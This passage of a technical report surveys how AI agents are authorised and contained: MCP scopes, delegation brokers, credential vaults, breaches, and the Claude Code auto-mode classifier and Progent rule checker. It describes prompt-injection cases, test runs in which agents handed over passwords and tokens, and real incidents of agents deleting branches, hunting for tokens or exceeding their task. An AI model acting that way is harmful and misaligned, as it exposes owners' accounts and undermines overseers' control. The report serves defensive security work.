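Surapani and colleagues give an example of what happens without attenuation. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own authority is read-only, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. An attenuated token, derived from the read-only grant, could not have authorised the payment. However, it would not have helped if the finance sub-agent had its own credential for the payment service, such as a standing login from its developer.

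### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common tool format, affect many agents. Developers now download the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The current rules, dated 28 July 2026, are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026).

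These rules make authorisation optional and apply to tool servers that an agent reaches over the web. A server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates directly with the client should instead take its credentials from the environment, which in practice often means a key in a settings file or variable. There may then be no consent page, and the key may have no scope or expiry date.

Where the rules apply, they add some requirements to the OAuth steps above. The client must name the tool server for which it wants a token, and the server must reject any token issued for a different server. A malicious tool server therefore cannot collect its users' tokens and use them elsewhere. If the tool server needs to call another service, such as a code host, it must use a separate token issued by that service and may not forward the one it received. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best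 Practices* justifies this ban on accountability as well as security grounds, because forwarded tokens can lead the other service's logs to attribute a request to the wrong party.

The same guidance describes how an intermediary can let an attacker bypass the consent page. Suppose a tool server connects many clients to one code host and uses a single identifier there for all of them. Once a user has approved that identifier, the code host sets a cookie and skips the consent page next time. An attacker registers a client with the tool server and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the cookie makes the code host skip the consent page, and the tool server sends the attacker a code that he can exchange for access in the user's name. To prevent this, the tool server has to get the user's consent for each client itself before it sends the user to the code host.

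#### How scopes accumulate

When a client first contacts a tool server without a token, the server should reply with the scopes the request needs. If it names none, the client asks for every scope the server advertises. The protocol's developers reason that a general-purpose client does not know what each scope is for, so the user can decide on the consent page. They also warn that users abandon long consent pages and that a thief can do far more with a broad token. How well this default works therefore depends on whether the server's developer advertised a short list.

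A client that later attempts something its token does not allow receives a refusal naming the missing scopes. It should then request a new token covering those scopes and all the ones it has already requested, so that the agent doesn't lose a permission it still needs. The authorisation server may grant less than the client requests, but the procedure has no step for giving up a scope once the agent has finished with it. Suppose the assistant reads some reported issues, obtains permission to write a fix, and then goes back to reading issues. It is now reading strangers' text with a token that can write.

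#### Agents without a person present

The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap acknowledges a larger gap. Authorisation "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", but more and more callers are agents that act for someone who is absent or start sub-agents that should have less authority. Existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived refresh tokens as a workaround. The protocol's maintainers plan to finish the DPoP specification and to define how agents identify themselves and exchange tokens. They aim for a release on 30 March 2027, but describe the roadmap as current thinking, not a commitment.

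Companies can partly address this with Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension that the Model Context Protocol developers now consider stable. An administrator decides centrally which tool servers employees may use, and employees find them connected when they first log in. This spares employees a series of consent pages they might not read, but if the administrator grants broad access, it applies to everyone.

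Many servers do not meet even the current rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues, which found that more than 40% of 7,973 public tool servers offered their tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

### Testing delegation against a hijacked model

Dantuluri and Sundi judge an agent system by assuming that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, then asking whether the agent can still exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it. They also require the system to make stolen credentials useless on other machines and to keep a record that links each action to its source.

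From this standard they derive eight requirements:

- a trail from every action back to a human grant
- authority that only narrows as agents pass it on
- tokens bound to one machine identity
- short token lifetimes
- automatic replacement of keys
- prompt revocation
- a log that nobody can quietly alter
- enforcement outside the model

They regard enforcement outside the model as the crucial kind, because if the model decides what to allow, an attacker who controls it can make it allow anything.

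Dantuluri and Sundi examined the default settings of three popular toolkits for building agents. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None met any of the eight requirements. The toolkits' developers do not claim to provide authorisation, so this is less a defect than a job left to whoever builds the agent. Dantuluri and Sundi rated MCP from its specification and gave it partial credit, mainly for short-lived tokens tied to one server. They found nothing in it that narrows authority as it passes from one agent to another. Their two tables disagree about MCP on key replacement, revocation and logging, so its ratings on those three points deserve little weight.

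Dantuluri and Sundi then built what they call an authorisation broker, which issues and checks tokens, in about 160 lines of Python. A person's login provides the first token. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and bound to the receiving agent's identity. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token's signature, holder and restrictions, and logs the chain of delegation. Revoking a token also disables the tokens derived from it.

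| Test | System with one broad bearer token | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Four attack scenarios | All succeeded | All blocked |
| Actions open to a compromised sub-agent, out of 8,100 | 8,100 | 1.5 on average |
| Forged tokens accepted, out of 200,000 | Not tested | 0 |
| Time to check one call | Not tested | About 2.6 microseconds |

In the drop from 8,100 actions to 1.5, the second figure comes from the experiment's set-up. The sub-agents' tasks in 2,000 randomly generated scenarios required 1.5 actions on average, and the broker allowed exactly those. The useful finding, which the paper also emphasizes, is that the damage stays the same size however many tools and resources a company adds. The scenarios came with the list of permitted actions already made, so the experiment doesn't test the harder job of turning a request such as "find the cause and fix it" into a short list of that kind.

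One of the four blocked attacks is the confused deputy, but the broker stops an injected instruction only if it falls outside the agent's grant. Suppose the assistant may read the export job's logs and send one message to the customer, and the customer's email contains a hidden request to paste the logs into the reply. The broker would approve both actions because they are within the grant, even if the logs contain other customers' data. Dantuluri and Sundi say that their design limits what an agent may do and on whose authority, and that controlling where data flows is separate work.

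The forgery result mostly shows that the code has no gross error, since random guesses against a keyed hash almost never succeed. The speed was measured on a laptop, and running the broker as a separate service would add network time, though probably still much less than the model takes to answer. None of the tests used a live model. The authors work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they have not released the code. Their design combines well-understood components in a sensible way, but nobody outside the company has yet been able to check how it performs.

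### What a valid token leaves open

Short lifetimes are most useful against forgotten credentials. If the stray token at PocketOS had already expired, the agent's call would have failed. Expiry does much less against an agent that misuses a token it received for its current task. The call at PocketOS took nine seconds, so even a token that expires in an hour would leave ample time for it. An agent can send a file of passwords to a stranger just as quickly, and that disclosure can't be undone.

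An expiry time is also an unreliable way to mark the end of a task. Surapani and colleagues note that a token can remain valid after the agent has finished, or expire halfway through and send the agent back for approval. If that happens often, people start to approve without reading, or choose an option that remembers their approval and grants broad access permanently. Surapani and colleagues suggest limiting a token by the number of uses and the state of the task as well as by time. For the reply to the customer, a token valid for one message would be much safer than one valid for ten minutes.

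A scope names an operation but not the purpose for which the owner delegated it. For example, "email.send" does not specify the recipient, the subject or the reason. A newer OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a client describe a particular transaction in structured fields, which could include the customer's address. The service has to support and enforce those fields. Someone also has to fill them in, and a model that does so after reading a hostile email may request more access than the owner intended.

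The provider therefore determines how narrowly an owner can restrict an agent's access, as Jer Crane found with his domain token at Railway. Large cloud providers let a customer write a role for a single resource, and GitHub's newer tokens can be limited to individual repositories, but a mail provider may offer only a sending permission that covers every recipient. An owner who needs tighter limits than the service offers has to put another program between the agent and the service.

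### Microsoft's case for a separate identity

In July 2026 Microsoft argued that organisations should treat every agent as a principal, meaning a party with its own identity, permissions and record. Each agent should have a dedicated account, a named person responsible for it and a written purpose. Its roles should match small tasks, such as drafting a ticket, and it should be able to call only approved tools. Microsoft recommends keeping the account stable but limiting how long its permissions last. An agent would normally have few permissions, gain a higher privilege for one piece of work and lose it afterwards.

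Microsoft says teams often cannot tell whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's delegated authority or a mixture, so after an incident the log may show which tool ran but not who authorised it or in what role. Microsoft wants each log entry to include the agent, its role and effective scope, the resource, the action, the user on whose behalf it acted and a code that links the entry to related ones in other systems. It also advises rehearsing how to shut an agent off, because disabling an account does not always cancel the tokens it already holds.

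Microsoft describes how an agent's permissions grow. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because this is quick and the agent only needs to read. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds. Instead of designing a new role, someone grants more write access than the fixes require, and nobody reviews it afterwards. Permissions can also grow across systems. Access to email, files, tickets and code may each look reasonable to the person who approved it, but nobody has considered what the agent can do with all of it combined.

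Microsoft sells identity management, and it presents these as common patterns without giving counts or named cases. Its account is still plausible because it fits the evidence of unused cloud permissions that Parkinson and colleagues cited.

The owner in the failed export could follow this advice by creating an account for the assistant, which would start with an empty mailbox and no access. The owner would then forward it the complaint, add it to one repository, and give it a role that can read the export job's logs and update the job. If the assistant created the stray cloud user, the cloud provider's log would show that it had done so. If the role didn't allow creating users, the assistant could not have created one. The reply to the customer would come from the assistant's own address, which is more honest than writing in the owner's name but may not be what the owner wanted.

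The following week a different job fails, and the owner adds a second repository. Someone shares the support team's folder so that the assistant can check earlier complaints, which also gives it access to everything staff later put there. Few of these steps feel like granting authority, and a shared folder usually has no expiry date. After a year, the account could have nearly as much access as the owner. Microsoft recommends regular reviews and warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent. Too much procedure is also a problem because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, people who find registration burdensome run unregistered agents on their own keys.

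An agent account that serves several people can also disclose one person's files to another. The account can access everything they have shared with it, and a service that identifies only the agent's account will check only that account's permissions. An employee with no access to payroll could ask the agent to summarise a payroll file that the finance manager shared with it. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, but without any hostile text. Logging the employee's name would help someone discover the disclosure later, but would not prevent it.

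Delegation avoids this because the employee's own rights limit the token. A service could also combine the two designs by allowing a request only if both the agent's account and the person it is acting for have permission. Surapani and colleagues consider this kind of check, made by the service itself using both identities, the closest to complete mediation. It requires agents, identity providers and services to have a common way to name both parties in a request, which for agents is still only in drafts and roadmaps.

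## Credential brokers

Even if the assistant has its own account, that account's token has to be stored somewhere. If the token is in a file or variable that the assistant's code can read, instructions in a hostile email may lead the assistant to reveal it. A credential broker keeps the token outside the sandbox and attaches it to the assistant's requests, so the assistant can use the account without having the token.

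### Agents that disclosed their secrets

*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes tests in which agents gave away the credentials they held. Kirk and Daly work for Okta, which sells identity management. They tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people often control through messages, with several underlying models.

In one test, an agent running on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual safety restrictions, was told to fill in the inquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. In the email address field, it entered everything in its credential store, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub token, although nobody had asked for them.

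More carefully trained models also disclosed secrets. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers played an attacker who had taken over the Telegram account the owner used to control the agent. The agent agreed that showing a token in the chat would be unsafe and displayed it on the computer's screen instead. After a reset wiped its memory of this, it sent a screenshot of that screen to the chat. In another test, an agent handed over the refresh token for a Gmail account, then warned that the owner should revoke it.

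Claude models often recognised and refused suspicious requests, and Kirk says in IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws* that an attacker has to work "long and slow". Kirk and Daly give no success rates, so their tests show that agents can disclose secrets but not how often they do. Their main recommendation doesn't depend on the rate, because an agent can't disclose a secret it never received.

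### One request through a broker

Suppose the assistant has written the two-line fix for the failed export and is about to open a GitHub pull request, which asks the owner to accept the change. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines, handles such requests through a proxy on the host computer. Docker's *Credentials* documentation page explains the mechanism.

1. Before the session, the owner stores a GitHub token in the host's keychain. Inside the sandbox, the variable where GitHub's tools look for a token contains only a placeholder.
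2. The assistant's code builds an ordinary request, with the placeholder in the header where the token would normally go.
3. The proxy intercepts the request and checks which sandbox sent it and where it is going.
4. If that sandbox may use a credential at that destination, the proxy reads the real token from the keychain and overwrites the header.
5. The proxy forwards the request to GitHub, which checks the token and opens the pull request. The reply returns through the proxy.
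6. The proxy logs the connection.

The header changes on the way out:

```
Sandbox to proxy:   Authorization: Bearer proxy-managed
Proxy to GitHub:    Authorization: Bearer <the real token>
```

The placeholder is there because many programs won't start if the variable is empty. It is the same text for everyone, so a thief gains nothing by copying it.

The proxy needs a rule for which traffic to match, the name of the header to write and the secret to put in it. In Docker's design, the owner supplies only the secret. The other two come from the agent's "kit", a configuration package that a third party may provide. Some services take the secret in the request body instead. For these, Docker has an experimental mode that replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in traffic to a chosen domain.

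### What brokering prevents

A broker stops the agent from reading the secret, so the agent can't leak it. A secret that enters an agent's conversation rarely stays in one place. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages as places that may keep a copy. A broker also stops an attacker from taking the secret from the agent and using it on another machine or after the session has ended.

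A credential broker does not stop the agent from misusing the service through the broker during the session. The agent can still perform any operation, on any resource, that both the credential and the broker allow. If the broker checks only which sandbox a request comes from and where it is going, the agent can do everything the credential allows at that address. If such a broker holds the owner's unrestricted GitHub token, the agent can delete any repository the owner can delete, without ever seeing the token.

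A broker would have helped at PocketOS by keeping the Railway token out of the file where the agent found it. But if the firm had given the broker the same token for the agent to use at Railway, the broker would have attached it to the deletion request. Brokers also don't stop data from leaving through an approved service, as happened with Cowork.

An agent may be able to obtain a new secret through the broker. Suppose the agent creates a cloud user and then asks the cloud provider for an access key for that user. The provider replies with the key, and the broker passes the reply to the sandbox. The agent now holds a working credential that the broker never stored and may not be able to revoke. To prevent this, the broker has to either refuse requests that create credentials or remove secrets from replies, unless the owner gives the broker a token that can't create credentials.

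### Repository access and the vault in Managed Agents

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that runs agents on long tasks for customers. In the first version, the agent loop and the code Claude wrote ran in one container, which also held the credentials. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose them. An attacker with those credentials could start new sessions without the original restrictions and give them work.

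Anthropic considered narrower tokens an obvious fix but did not want to rely on them alone, because that assumes Claude can't do much harm with a limited token, and this assumption becomes less safe as models improve. Instead, the company moved the agent loop out of the container and aimed to make the tokens unreachable from the sandbox where the code runs.

When a sandbox starts, the service uses a repository's access token to download the code and adds the token to Git's settings for the remote copy. The agent can then fetch and upload changes without handling the token. For other tools, a vault outside the sandbox stores the OAuth tokens. Claude calls these tools through a proxy, sending a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the outside service, so the agent loop never receives the credential.

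The repository arrangement is harder to assess. Git normally stores a token included in a remote's address in a plain text file in the downloaded project, where any program with access to the project can read it. Anthropic says that its tokens are unreachable from the sandbox but does not explain how it keeps them out of that file. Code that Claude wrote could read a token stored there, even though the token would be absent from Claude's conversation. This uncertainty does not apply to the vault arrangement, because the proxy uses the credential entirely outside the sandbox.

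### CB4A and the choice between proxying and minting

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes a general design for brokers. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft is one person's proposal and has no official standing. It describes three ways for a broker to give an agent access.

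| | Proxy | Minted token | Handed-over credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | Nothing the service would accept | A temporary, narrower token | The real credential, until the broker has it revoked |
| Main drawback | Extra delay, and the proxy must understand every service's format | The service must be able to issue short-lived tokens | If revocation fails, the credential stays valid |
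| Hartman's advice | Use where a service can't check key-bound tokens | Use by default | Use only for old services with no alternative |

In the minting model, the broker uses a stored credential to obtain a short-lived token from the service, and the agent then calls the service directly. Hartman considers the proxy the strongest form of isolation but prefers minting, because a proxy slows each call, can become a bottleneck and stops all work if it fails. The large cloud providers and GitHub already issue suitable short-lived tokens.

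Minting tokens for the agent removes part of the protection a broker provides, because the agent again holds a credential worth stealing. Hartman addresses this by binding each token to a key with DPoP, but the agent holds that key too, so code that can read its memory could copy both before the token expires. Services that don't support DPoP still need a proxy, which in Hartman's design checks the signature and then attaches the real credential.

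CB4A also separates approving requests from holding credentials. One component approves or refuses requests and has no access to credentials. A second can access the credential vault but acts only on a signed approval from the first. An attacker who takes over the first component can therefore approve requests but can't read the vault. The agent requests access by submitting a signed form that lists the service, action, resource, duration and reason. The approving component must ignore the reason, which is included only to help investigators after an incident. This rule is sensible because a hijacked agent could write a convincing reason.

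A compromised agent will bypass the broker if it can reach the service another way. Hartman therefore recommends blocking direct network connections to any service behind a proxy and keeping the vault out of the agent's reach. This means a broker needs the same file and network limits as a sandbox. Hartman also recommends putting decoy credentials in the store, so that any attempt to use one raises an alarm. If the log is unavailable, the broker must issue no credentials.

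The CB4A draft was still in its first version in late August 2026 and was due to expire on 30 September 2026. It is one of several dozen individual drafts on agents' identity and delegation. Sweeney (2026) calls CB4A the closest of these in architecture to the *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, which is a separate proposal rather than a successor and expires on 29 January 2027. The two differ on what an agent may hold. In Sweeney's protocol, the agent receives a token that only the broker accepts, and the broker makes every call and returns only the service's answer. In CB4A, Hartman accepts that an agent will briefly hold a token that works directly with the service.

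### A test of one vault

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and four colleagues at Corvic AI tested the company's own broker, Corvic Security Vault. Code in the product's sandbox receives the name of a connection instead of its credential, and the broker adds the credential to requests sent to the address configured for that connection.

Two experiments used one connection each, to GitHub and to FRED, an economic data service. They included 16 probes in all, each with its expected outcome recorded in advance.

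| What the probes checked | What happened |
|---|---|
| Whether code without a credential could make an authenticated call to GitHub | The call succeeded |
| Whether the credential appeared in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, in 12 common file locations or in the request as the code saw it | No trace of it |
| Whether the broker sent the credential to three services that return whatever they receive | They received no credential |
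| Whether it attached the GitHub credential to a request to OpenAI | OpenAI replied that authentication was missing |
| Whether the sandbox could obtain a cloud identity of its own | Both addresses that might supply one timed out |

The successful call to GitHub is important, because without it the other results could have come from a sandbox with no working network connection.

All 16 probes had the expected security outcome, but one of the two connections did not work. FRED requires its key in the web address, and the vault put it in a header, so FRED rejected the call. The paper reports this failure openly, but the count of 16 leaves it out because security and function were scored separately, which is reasonable. The failure is a small example of Hartman's point that a proxy has to understand each service's format.

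The test was also narrow. It used fixed probes, and nobody tried to adapt an attack to the results. It did not cover redirects, the capture of refresh tokens, browser tools or a compromised destination. The search for secrets was limited to familiar formats and could have missed others. The test also did not include a standard set of prompt injection attacks against an agent using the vault, which the paper describes as the most valuable next step.

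Kenney and colleagues also rated the danger of eight threats from 1 to 25, with and without the vault. With the vault, their rating fell from 25 to 4 for secrets pasted into prompts and from 25 to 12 for prompt injection. The rating for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because a broker does not narrow what a valid token allows. These ratings are judgments, not measurements. The last one is somewhat credible, because a company selling a broker has little reason to understate what the broker does.

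### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

A broker that checks the wrong thing can itself send the secret to an attacker. Docker Sandboxes 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, added a step in which the developer approves a kit's request for a credential. The product recorded the service and domains the developer approved. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), the security researcher Peyton Kennedy found that the proxy never checked the recorded domains.

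The proxy checked only that the developer had approved the service by name. It then sent the real key to whatever domains the current version of the kit listed. An update to an approved kit could therefore make the proxy send a developer's Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an unapproved server without a new approval prompt. The log recorded that the connection was allowed, but not that the proxy had attached a key. Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces Docker's description of the flaw, which also identifies the missing check.

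Kennedy, of the security company Endor Labs, demonstrated the flaw with a dummy key and his own test server. Thirteen built-in integrations shared the faulty code, though he tested only Anthropic's. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026, and PCQuest reports that the new version enforces the approved destinations for both API keys and OAuth credentials. As of 1 December, nobody had reported an attack that used the flaw.

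Kennedy and Docker disagree about its severity. Kennedy scored it 6.9 and Docker 5.6 on the newer of two common ten-point scales, and Kennedy scored it 8.2 on the older one. Their scores on the newer scale differ partly because they disagree about whether to count harm to the account that the stolen key opens. This matters little for most software, but leaving that harm out seems wrong for a broker, whose purpose is to protect those accounts.

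The virtual machine and the placeholder worked as intended in keeping the key from the agent's code, but the proxy still sent the key out. The damage would have depended on what the key gave access to. Docker's stored secrets apply by default to every sandbox on a machine, so a redirected key could be the one the developer uses for every project. Owners who use a broker still have good reason to store narrowly scoped tokens in it.

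### Many customers' tokens in one place

A broker on the owner's computer stores one person's secrets, while a hosted broker may store secrets for thousands of customers. Composio, a company that connects AI agents to outside services, suffered a breach in May 2026. In its statement (Composio, 2026), the company distinguishes what it knows the attacker obtained from what the attacker could probably reach.

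| What | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub connections | 5,001 | Leaked |
| Gmail connections | 12 | Leaked |
| Connections to about two dozen other services | 29 | Leaked, though many were Composio's own test accounts |
| API keys for Composio itself | 5,241 | In a cache the attacker "likely had access to" |

About 0.3% of active connections were leaked, which implies that Composio held about 1.7 million active connections. The attacker first gained access to an internal AI tool that monitored the company's systems, then to the systems that repair faulty connections, and could eventually run code in the sandbox where Composio executes tools. One of the leaked GitHub tokens was Composio's own and gave access to its production code.

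Composio confirmed that tokens had leaked, but as of its last update, on 27 May, it was still investigating and would not say whether the attacker had used them to read users' emails, messages or project data.

The company revoked tokens at about 100 services and asked more than 50 providers to look for exposed credentials. It could not revoke the tokens for some connections, a share it put at under 5%. It warned that deleting a connection in Composio does not necessarily cancel the token at the provider. It also changed an interface that could return stored access tokens to customers so that it always hides them.

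Some of the people affected had no direct relationship with Composio. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* reports that the company used Composio to connect to outside data sources, and that the breach affected a small number of its customers' GitHub tokens. Hyperagent's own systems were not involved. So an owner who connects an account to one company's agent may have a token stored at another.

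Similar breaches followed. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*, in June an attacker added code to an integration service run by Klue, a business software company, and collected the OAuth tokens that Klue's customers used for Salesforce and other services. In October, an intruder reached an old system at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the affected service, OpenCode Console, held teams' keys for AI models so that individual members did not have to see them. The breach affected 1.4% of its users.

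Hartman uses a related case to argue for brokers. In March 2026, attackers planted credential-stealing code in LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to send requests to AI providers. The case also shows a danger of brokers, since LiteLLM holds companies' provider keys and attaches them to requests, much as a broker does. Minting short-lived tokens does not remove the danger, because the broker still needs a longer-lived credential to mint them.

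Composio says it is moving towards letting customers hold their own encryption keys. That should make a stolen database less useful, but the broker still has to decrypt a token to use it, and an attacker running code at that point might be able to read the token.

A local broker would let the small company in the failed export keep its credentials out of a service that attackers might target because thousands of others use it, but the owner has to keep the broker updated and protect the computer it runs on. A hosted broker may have a professional security team and can work while the owner's laptop is off. Hartman advises customers to examine the provider's security carefully and wants each customer's vault isolated from the rest.

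### Signed requests, databases and browsers

A proxy can replace a placeholder with the real secret when the secret itself is sent in a web request, but not when the secret is used to sign the request. Amazon's cloud services, for example, normally require the client to use its secret key to compute a signature from the request's address, some of its headers and its contents. Amazon performs the same calculation and compares the results. If the assistant's code signs with a placeholder, the signature is wrong, and the proxy has to discard it and compute a new one with the real key. To do that, the proxy has to follow Amazon's signing format in detail. As of May 2026, Docker's built-in support for Amazon covered only Bedrock, a service for running AI models, so it would not have helped the assistant read the export job's logs elsewhere in Amazon's cloud.

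A broker can instead issue temporary AWS keys and let the assistant's code sign its own requests. The code can then read those keys and leak them before they expire.

For SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers and transferring code with Git, a helper program on the host can hold the private key and produce signatures on request. Docker lets code in the sandbox request signatures from this program, but the code can't copy the key. These requests don't normally include the purpose of the login, so a hijacked assistant could use the helper to log in to any server that accepts the key and that the sandbox's network rules permit.

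Databases often use their own protocols, which a web proxy can't interpret. Many also require the client to prove during login that it has the password without sending it, so the broker has no password field to fill in. The broker would itself have to log in to the database and then relay the assistant's queries, using separate software for each kind of database.

Browser sessions are even harder to protect. A broker could enter the owner's password on a login page without showing it to the assistant, but the website would then give the browser a cookie that keeps the owner logged in. For many sites, that cookie works like a bearer token, and code that can read the browser's files may be able to copy it. In one of Kirk and Daly's tests, an agent opened a separate browser in which the owner was not logged in to X. The agent accepted a suggestion to copy the cookies from the owner's browser,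 but ran into technical problems when it tried.

If the browser ran outside the sandbox and the assistant controlled it only through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, the assistant could not access the cookie file. It could still do almost anything the logged-in owner could do on the site, including opening a settings page that displays a new access key.

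## Checking each action before it happens

A broker that checks only which agent sent a request and where it is going can't distinguish a useful deletion from a disastrous one. That requires examining the individual call, including its target and contents. A person, a second model or a program that applies fixed rules can do this, and each makes different mistakes.

### People and the approval prompt

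In Claude Code's manual mode, users approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that constant clicking leads to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% approval rate shows that most prompts interrupt the user without changing what happens, which gives people a reason to stop reading them. It doesn't prove that they do, because if 93% of the proposed actions were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93%. Measuring attention requires knowing which actions were dangerous.

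In August 2026 Anthropic cited a more direct test, in which it injected dangerous commands into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports that the testers caught 13.6% of the commands. Paid testers may take less care than someone whose own database is at risk, so an expert working on a live system might do much better. But even at three times that rate, people would miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

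### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a second model. When it launched on 24 March 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) described it as an alternative to the setting that turns off every permission prompt.

Anthropic designed it mainly for overeager actions and honest mistakes, and drew on a log of incidents among its own staff. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it might have belonged to someone else. Another agent got a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS appears to have done.

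Claude Code allows some calls without consulting the second model. These include tools that only read or search, actions covered by narrow exceptions the user has set, and edits to files in the project folder, which people can review and undo through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside accounts, goes to the second model, a classifier that decides whether the user authorised the action. When auto mode starts, it suspends broad exceptions such as "allow any Python command", because they would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass the classifier.

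The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something harmful, or the results of earlier calls, which might contain an attacker's text. So if the agent cancels job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. A separate detector scans results for prompt injection and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

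The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage reasons about the same material more carefully. A blocked agent gets the reason and can try a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code asks the user what to do, or stops if no user is present.

Anthropic published these results in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

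| Test | Sample | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls by Anthropic staff, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed.

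In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took one user's instruction to "Clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the repository's history. The owner in the failed export could cause the same confusion by saying "clean up whatever is causing this".

An outside test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found far more misses. It used 128 requests with a clear goal but an unclear target, scope or level of risk, on tasks such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed. By these figures, about 51 of the 115 never reached the classifier, and the paper identifies unchecked file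 edits as a particular cause. The classifier missed about 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it judged. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because the requests were deliberately ambiguous and another Claude model labelled the actions with some human checking, but they do show that auto mode is weakest when the user's instruction is vague.

According to Hyrax, auto mode caught 89% of the injected commands in the August study, while people missed most of them. Injected commands were probably easier to recognise than actions of doubtful scope. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cited the comparison to justify making auto mode the default on several plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while scripted runs still started in manual mode. In March Anthropic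 had said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action, and that it did not replace such review on high-stakes systems, but the August result suggests that few people review so carefully.

### Rules that a program enforces

A program that applies fixed rules gives the same answer every time, and a persuasive email can't change that answer. But it is hard to write rules that fit the task. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security instructions that developers write in plain language for Claude Code. An automated estimate put the share that the product's built-in permission rules could enforce at 16.6%, and human annotators' labels supported a much lower figure. For example, the rules can't enforce "never commit secrets" because no permission pattern inspects the content of a file.

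In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model writes new rules for each task and a conventional program enforces them. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. The program blocks a call if any rule forbids it or if no rule allows it. The agent then gets an error message and can continue with the rest of the task.

The model writes the first set of rules from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything an outsider could have written. For the failed export, the rules might develop like this:

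```
Start:             allow read_thread  when thread = "export failing"
                   allow read_logs    when job = "export"
                   allow send_email   when to = anyone

After the thread:  allow send_email   when to = the customer
After the logs:    allow write_file   when repo = "export-service"
```

The change after the thread narrows the agent's permissions, so Progent applies it automatically. The change after the logs adds a permission, so it needs approval. A change is an expansion if the new rules allow any call that the old rules didn't, and a narrowing otherwise. Progent searches for such a call with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a logical formula. The language model that proposed the change has no part in this decision, so hostile text can't make an expansion pass as a narrowing.

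Hostile text can still influence which permissions remain. If the email says "please reply to my other address", the model might narrow the allowed recipients to an attacker's address. The solver would accept this because the original rules allowed the assistant to write to anyone.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, now an old model, on two collections of simulated tasks with planted attacks. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers office work, banking, travel and chat, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

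In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee did not affect the results. They measure how well a model can write rules for simulated tasks. The initial rules, without updates, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the person had far fewer decisions to make than if they had to approve every command.

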